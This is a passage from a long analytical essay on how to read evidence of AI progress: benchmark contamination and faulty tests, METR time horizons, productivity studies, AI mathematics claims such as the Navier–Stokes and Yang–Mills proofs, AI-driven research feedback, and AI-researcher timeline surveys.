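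The higher score should not be dismissed, because people use notebooks too, and an employer who buys an AI system also gets its harness. OpenAI's features may help with any long task, which would make them part of what the system can do, or they may happen to suit these games, in which case some of the 37-point gap reflects the insight of OpenAI's engineers. Running the same harness, unchanged, on games of a kind its designers had never seen would help separate these explanations. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and neither score would support that claim.

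### Why a high score can mislead

Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, and the model then reproduces memorized answers instead of working them out. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that leading models had been trained on some of these problems and that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

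OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. These problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct code could still fail them, while one that had memorised the published solutions would pass, so a score close to 100% would be a reason to suspect memorisation. Mathematics benchmarks have had faulty problems too, and Epoch's 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

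Even tests without such errors can differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself had pointed out. A program must be able to score each task, which excludes most work that depends on taste or value judgements. The model doesn't deal with other people, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

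I think he overstates his case. A system that can't do a clean eight-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one, so progress on clean tasks removes one obstacle. But METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Clean tasks probably also exaggerate the rate of progress. Benchmark designers prefer tasks where a computer can check the answer, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks, so developers train models hardest on the kind of work that the tests contain. Scores would rise faster than general ability even if nobody cheated and no test material leaked.

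Marcus objects to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. He has a point, since multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time, while folding a shirt takes a person seconds and many robots have failed at it. In software, though, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so human time is a useful guide there.

The people in METR's sample were also new to each project, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

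Finally, a 50% success rate is a low standard, and letting the model try again often doesn't help. In METR's tests, GPT-5 attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the BoxNet puzzles, more attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

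### Results from real work

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do for programmers now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic employees recently told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, with no comparison group.

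A real gain at one step may barely affect the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how AI changed several stages of software development, and MIT Sloan summarised their results in September 2026. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise in proportion.

One would expect this if writing code is a minority of the work. Suppose it takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so total time falls by about 26%, and developers can release about 35% more. To go much further, AI would have to speed up reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. This does not explain why downloads stayed flat. People may have as much software as they want, or the extra releases may not be worth having.

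OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives better evidence on what current agents can do alone. It tracks how often coding agents completed tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

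Roughly fitting METR's curve to these figures, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for the March results and 2.2 hours for the October results. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's own trend. But the slope of the curve also changed, and the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

The estimate is weak because it comes from a curve through two points, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. But it agrees with a fuller analysis, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the writer Ramez Naam. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Agents' ability to sometimes finish long tasks seems to be improving much faster than their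 reliability on short ones.

Naam also compares these numbers with the horizons that ECI scores would predict, and finds the predictions 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because the task lengths are based on the working speeds of different people. If experts who know a project work ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the upper limit Naam reports, a factor of three or four remains to be explained by the messiness of real work and other differences. That would put real work less than a year behind the benchmark if both kept doubling every four or five months. Naam thinks they won't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. Four months is a short record, but I would watch this comparison most closely because it comes from work inside companies that have a strong incentive to make their agents succeed.

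### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Both sides of a recurring argument about AI tests are partly right about ARC-AGI. When a model passes a test and sceptics respond with a harder one, enthusiasts accuse them of moving the goalposts, and sceptics reply that the old test didn't measure what people thought it did.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a program that solved his first test at human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally call for human-like intelligence. By 2025 he gave passing less weight, presenting the tests as a low bar and success on them as a modest step. But he called o3's result a genuine breakthrough at the time, which is more than many sceptics would have conceded. He also acknowledged that about half of the first test's puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search.

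Models reached 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in under a year, although Chollet designed it to stop them from exploiting weak puzzles. If they had passed ARC-AGI-1 only by exploiting such puzzles, they should have stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-2. Models then also made quick progress on ARC-AGI-3, which uses a different kind of puzzle. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data, and anyone who believed that in 2019 should be much less confident of it now.

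But the same systems fail at three-quarters of one kind of routine programming task inside OpenAI, so solving such puzzles does not mean that a system can learn any new task as people do. The tests measured a real ability, but a narrower one than either Chollet or his critics supposed.

For many years, Marcus's main complaint has been that neural networks are unreliable and make elementary mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The slow growth of the 80% horizon for OpenAI's models supports him, although today's systems are unreliable at far harder work than the systems he first criticised were.

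Enthusiasts also change their criteria, usually after seeing the result. As they repeat it, they start to describe a 16-hour horizon on self-contained software tasks as the ability to do two days of anyone's job, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects.

### Abilities that may be missing

Some people building these systems agree with the sceptics about what the systems lack. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes problems that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks researchers still have to solve. Models don't keep learning from experience after training, and they lose track of information over long tasks. They also reason inconsistently, solving difficult mathematics and then making a basic logical error.

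The newest models still have that last problem. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

Another gap is in physical work, which text and code benchmarks can't measure. For each of these abilities, we can name in advance a result that would show a system has it.

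| Ability | A result that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Learning on the job | In three months at an unfamiliar firm, the system improves as much as a person hired the same day, and its developers don't retrain it |
| Lasting memory | Six months into a project, it applies early decisions as accurately as the people who worked on it |
| Reliability | It completes at least 99% of new day-long tasks at the first attempt |
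| Judgement | Experts who don't know who wrote each research plan choose the system's as often as those of experienced researchers |
| Physical work | Robots do a trade such as plumbing, in houses they have never seen, as well as a qualified person |

The reliability test would need hundreds of tasks. A system with a true success rate of 99% fails one task in a hundred on average, so a short run of successes proves little. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Timing people on 300 day-long tasks would take one expert more than a year of working days. METR's January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so for now nobody could demonstrate 99% reliability on tasks this long, even if a system had it.

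How much a missing ability matters depends on how human-level AI is defined. HLMI requires physical work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not. Reliability matters for both, since no employer would call an assistant better than a professional if it failed one short task in five.

Learning on the job probably matters most to whether current methods are enough. The parameters of today's models normally stay fixed once training ends, but a good harness lets a model write notes and read them later, and OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this can help a lot in a game. New employees do more than collect notes, because after three months they also notice things they would have missed in their first week. If a model with notes kept improving in the same way, it wouldn't matter much that its parameters never changed. If it stopped improving after a few days while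 its human colleagues kept getting better, developers would need a way to keep training it safely on the job, which may or may not be an extension of current methods.

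## What would show that AI can go beyond human level?

A system can lack some human abilities and still outperform everyone at others. Machines have beaten the best humans at particular games since the 1990s, and the arguments for a general ceiling at human level are weak. It is less clear how much a superhuman result in one field should raise confidence that AI can exceed the best humans across nearly all cognitive work.

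### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned. It could only play chess. People who expected general AI within decades and people who never expected it could both have predicted that faster chips would win at chess, so the match should hardly have changed their minds.

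AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than AlphaGo because it shows that a learning system can exceed human ability without human examples, at least in games. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. The next year, DeepMind started AlphaGo Zero with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Much the same method soon worked for chess.

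Board games suit machines unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can work out the result of any move without trying it in the real world. Every finished game has a definite result. Games also take few resources to play, so the program can practise as much as its developers like. By contrast, a hospital manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and can't run the hospital a million times to compare the alternatives.

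Even in Go, superhuman programs have had surprising weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. He slowly encircled its stones, a strategy that good human players rarely lose to. Another program had found the strategy by searching for KataGo's mistakes.

### From exam questions to open problems

Mathematics has some of the same advantages as Go. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so a model can try a proof, find the faulty step and try again without a human referee. But a mathematician has far more possible moves than a Go player, and no final score shows which theorems are worth proving. The models that do mathematics are language models that can also write software and summarise contracts, so their success is better evidence about general ability than Deep Blue's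 was.

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. In mid-2024 high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. When Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in the original benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month.

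Few mathematicians could have solved all the Tier 4 problems, because the set covers so many specialities. But mathematicians already knew the answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can do mathematics nobody has done before, which open problems test directly.

Many of the best-known attempts concern the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2025 an OpenAI manager made the first big claim, that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it was mistaken. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, had missed.

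Later solutions were real but hard to interpret. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that companies announce their successes and not their failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with most of these problems by fixing the test in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, about a tenth of the unsolved list. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

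Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. One of them, from 1931, was the oldest on the list. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős believed that any such set of n numbers must contain a number that is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is big enough. It solved this problem in two of four attempts.

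All this cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them. The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a result the proof relied on.

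According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came in a large release by OpenAI that month. OpenAI's unreleased model is probably well ahead of Astra, but nobody has published its score under the $300 limit.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that the company's unreleased model had proved that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

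About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. This is more like the work of a large, very fast research institute than that of a single brilliant mathematician.

People also helped. OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after others had solved a similar problem for frictionless fluids, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. Human mathematicians were getting close too. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, built on an approach by two other mathematicians and, using Anthropic's models, proved in August that the equations for frictionless fluids can blow up. Buckmaster and Alpöge later alleged that OpenAI had used their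 data and ideas. OpenAI denies this, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped train its models.

A Lean check gives strong evidence that a theorem is true, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. Astra corrected the proof's incorrect factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers have a similar mismatch. At one step, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the nearest result in the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean version can't confirm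 it.

Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have found its 166 pages very hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Even if it settles the question, a proof that other people can't use doesn't do everything a mathematician's proof does, which limits what the model can replace.

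### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. That gives a success rate of about 9% (372 out of 4,000), but the figure is rough because a group may contain several results, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some may turn out to be wrong.

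Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI began withdrawing manuscripts within two days of releasing them. A single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 more.

The best-known result is about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture on the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. OpenAI claims to have ruled out zeros in a region where nobody had been able to before. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

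Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects other reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, and he worries most about the results that haven't been checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era. These opinions are compatible, because badly written papers can contain important theorems.

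OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. One was that it had solved the first of the two parts of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. That part is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The other part, which OpenAI did not claim to have solved, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called it a "very important milestone" but guessed that a proof of the mass gap is a long way off.

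Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that OpenAI has solved even half of the problem. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official text excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless other methods establish further properties of the theory. He objects that the theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI advertised, not that the logic of the Lean proof is wrong. No proof checker could have detected this discrepancy.

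| Claim | What has passed a computer check | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | All five | How many new ideas they contain |
| Navier–Stokes | A Lean proof of blow-up | Whether the separate written proof is correct |
| October manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | Most of the rest, and how many results are new |
| Yang–Mills | A Lean proof of about a million lines | Whether the theorem is strong enough for the first part of the prize problem |

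### How far mathematics is evidence for everything else

AI is now superhuman at some mathematics, in the sense that it has settled questions that the best mathematicians had failed to settle. Even without the unchecked manuscripts, these results are strong evidence that training on human writing does not limit a model to what people already know.

Solving problems is only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right lemmas, the intermediate statements on the way to a theorem, than to prove them. In an example from computer science, outside researchers, not the model, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also settled a harder problem than the one the model had been given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report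 from December.

The physicist Vishnu Jejjala says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the Yang–Mills problem had a fixed target, a known strategy and an answer that a computer could check line by line. A theory of quantum gravity has none of these, and physicists don't agree on what they would need to prove. Most management, law and experimental science is more like quantum gravity in this respect, although usually much easier.

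Current systems are also much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of their longer research tasks in the month that the company published hundreds of results in mathematics. The model behind those results is stronger than the released ones, so the comparison isn't exact. But it is a good reason not to assume that an AI that makes a breakthrough in mathematics is equally capable at everything else.

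### AI research done by AI

If AI could do AI research, superhuman ability in one field might lead to superhuman ability in the others, because better models would find better training methods, which would produce still better models. Some of this work suits machines because a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

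2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months. Progress speeds up by itself only if r is greater than 1, and at exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate. This is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis that researchers could try to measure.

Measuring r is difficult because companies have added chips and researchers at the same time, and the gains could have come from either. The model also assumes ideas are the only bottleneck. If AI researchers have to wait to run experiments on the same chips, doubling their number won't double the research, and r would have to be higher to compensate.

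As long as people do much of the research, they limit how much AI can speed it up. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. Anthropic was measuring itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

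OpenAI also graded itself when it announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. The intern may be useful, but it doesn't automate the whole research process, because people choose the questions and intervene in much of the work.

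Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models might do better. Still, the failure is informative because agents that could do the programming didn't produce research that experts would accept.

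A strong feedback loop should also make progress accelerate, but Epoch's capabilities index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, with Anthropic's models a partial exception. AI may still be contributing, because its help could be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Results that would change the estimate

Verified discoveries in several sciences would be the best evidence for broad superhuman ability. For example, one general system might propose a drug that works in trials, a material with properties nobody had achieved, and an economic policy that beats the experts' choice in a randomised trial. Laboratory results would be especially valuable because the model could not have been trained on them using a proof checker. The evidence would be weaker if each discovery came from a different specialised program.

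Blind review would test whether experts value AI's work when they don't know where it came from. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, has already tried this in mathematics. Its contributors supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, and thirty referees judged 39 AI-written submissions double-blind. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Those proofs matched work people had already done. In a harder test, referees would review a mix of AI and human papers on open questions and judge which were more important.

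To show that AI research is speeding itself up, a company would need to improve its algorithms faster for several years without a matching increase in chips or staff. It could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI tools and compare their progress with that of teams that have them. An outside group should score the results, since researchers have badly misjudged their own productivity before.

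The strongest evidence on the other side would be years of rapid gains in mathematics and programming with little improvement in fields where a computer can't check the answer. If someone gives current methods a 40% chance of producing broadly superhuman AI, and thinks this pattern is three times as likely if those methods can't produce it, seeing the pattern should lower their estimate to about 18%. A new method that learned well from slow and ambiguous feedback could still succeed.

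## What do researchers, forecasters and laboratory leaders predict, and how far does the wording matter?

In October 2026, more than a fifth of the AI researchers in a small poll said that human-level AI already existed. A few months earlier, the median expert on a larger panel had given a 20% chance that it would not arrive this century. The two groups had seen much the same test results, but they were answering different questions about different thresholds, so their answers have to be read alongside the questions.

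### Four surveys of AI researchers

The most widely cited predicted dates come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the larger of which drew 2,778 responses.

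| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers who were asked the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore don't account for wars or legal bans, and someone who thinks either is likely should expect HLMI later than the forecast dates.

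AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023, and that 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. The 2042 forecast is the newest in the series, but researchers made it before most of the evidence that matters now, including GPT-5, the last two ARC-AGI tests and the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

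The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers revised their forecasts for individual tasks much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a task that people expect in five years can't come 13 years sooner. But researchers also gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that both surveys covered, while giving an earlier date for HLMI, which requires all of those tasks. This looks more like a change in general outlook than a sum of separate estimates, so the 13-year shift in the HLMI date may reflect one impression that thousands of people formed at the same time. The new outlook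 may still be right, since ChatGPT was real evidence about how broad a single system could be.

### From three answers to one curve

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each a probability and a number of years, rather than a single date or a full curve. Half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given three periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and give a probability for each.

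The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. This gives each person a probability for every year, including years they were not asked about. For each year, the analysts take the mean of these probabilities across people, and the headline date is the year in which the mean reaches 50%.

The 2023 survey averages probabilities rather than years because a few enormous answers can make the mean number of years meaningless. When respondents had to say how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

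Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and questioned each step of the original method. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points, so the fitted curve sometimes changes a respondent's answers. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that match every answer exactly hardly changed the overall result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

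The choice of average matters more. Suppose three people give chances of 2%, 5% and 80% for the same year. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. Answers on FAOL were similarly skewed for early dates. The median chance given for the next twenty years was 2%, but a few enthusiasts raised the mean to 12%. For late dates, sceptics lower the mean. If a fifth of respondents think something will never happen, the mean can't go above 80%, however certain everybody else is.

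| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

Adamczewski prefers the last row, which treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. When the questions are kept apart, his method and the original one produce similar 50% dates, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the people who answered about occupations. Using the median does narrow the range, because it ignores how far the extreme answers lie from the rest. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

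He is more confident that a single date misleads readers. For 2048, the middle half of his combined curves range from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. By 2100, the FAOL answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so an "average expert" would represent hardly anyone. The narrow band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the experts disagree.

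### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

In every round, the forecast date for FAOL has been at least 56 years later than the one for HLMI, although the two thresholds are nearly equivalent and the dates should be close. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should hold the same views on average.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. One difference is that before answering the FAOL question, people give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. They have therefore already spent several minutes thinking about hard cases. The HLMI question's "every task" is more abstract, and a researcher may picture benchmark tasks. People may also feel that a job is more than its tasks, because somebody has to decide which task to do next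 and take the blame if it goes wrong. If so, the FAOL group has noticed something about work that the HLMI group missed.

The instruction to assume no disruption to science appears only in the HLMI question, but it probably explains little of the difference between the forecasts. Leaving it out would add half a century to a forecast only if respondents expected a very long interruption to science.

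The second framing effect comes from the two answer formats. In 2023 the fitted date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away among people who had to name years, and 34 years away among people who had to give probabilities. The same survey could have reported 2040 or 2057. The raw answers show the same gap:

| | Median answer when asked for a year | Median answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
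| HLMI | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

A likely reason is that each format suggests an answer. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that there is such a year, whereas a doubtful person asked for the chance within ten years can just give a small number. Nobody has shown which format produces more accurate forecasts, and AI Impacts combines the two in its published dates.

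Adamczewski defends blending HLMI and FAOL answers by comparing it to blending the two formats, which everyone already accepts, though neither blend is anyone's actual opinion. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable rather than divided. His practical argument is stronger. Of 20 papers he examined that cite the 2023 survey, seven quote a date for human-level AI, and six of those quote only the HLMI date. Reporting the results separately was supposed to preserve the nuance, but in practice most readers see only that earlier date.

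Another survey result gives some support to the HLMI answers. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each estimate covers only one research area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

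Small changes to the threshold could also matter. For a survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. If the last few tasks are the hardest, including "almost" could make the predicted date years earlier.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

A response rate of 10% or 15% is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but even a modest difference can distort the result. Suppose half of the people who reply expect HLMI within twenty years, but only 39% of the others do. If one in ten replies, the true share is about 40% rather than the 50% the survey reports, because nonrespondents make up 90% of the group.

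Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it shouldn't attract people who want to promote a cause. The organisers pay respondents and send many reminders. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4%.

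The organisers also looked up who had not replied. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average. People who took their first degree in Asia replied 84% as often as the average, and they tend to expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier. These checks are better than those in most surveys, but they cover only differences the organisers could look up. Much of Grace's defence also concerns the answers about extinction, not the dates.

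Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive. AI Impacts can fairly use this to show that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. But it also means that most of the predicted dates come from people who hadn't thought much about the question beforehand, which may be why the wording affects their answers so strongly.

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, it would still leave out people who never joined the field. Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to go into it.

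The most important people missing from AI Impacts' sample probably work at the leading AI companies. Those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on, and according to Portfolio, the organisers think company staff are underrepresented. Company researchers see models months before anyone else, and in 2026 these included one that was producing new mathematics. They also hold shares in their employers and spend their days with colleagues who chose the same work. Adding them would very likely make the average forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

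Interviews can reach such people but have worse selection problems. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found them through its own contacts, and it admits that safety staff are overrepresented and that those who agreed mostly had something to say, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

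### Do researchers think current methods are enough?

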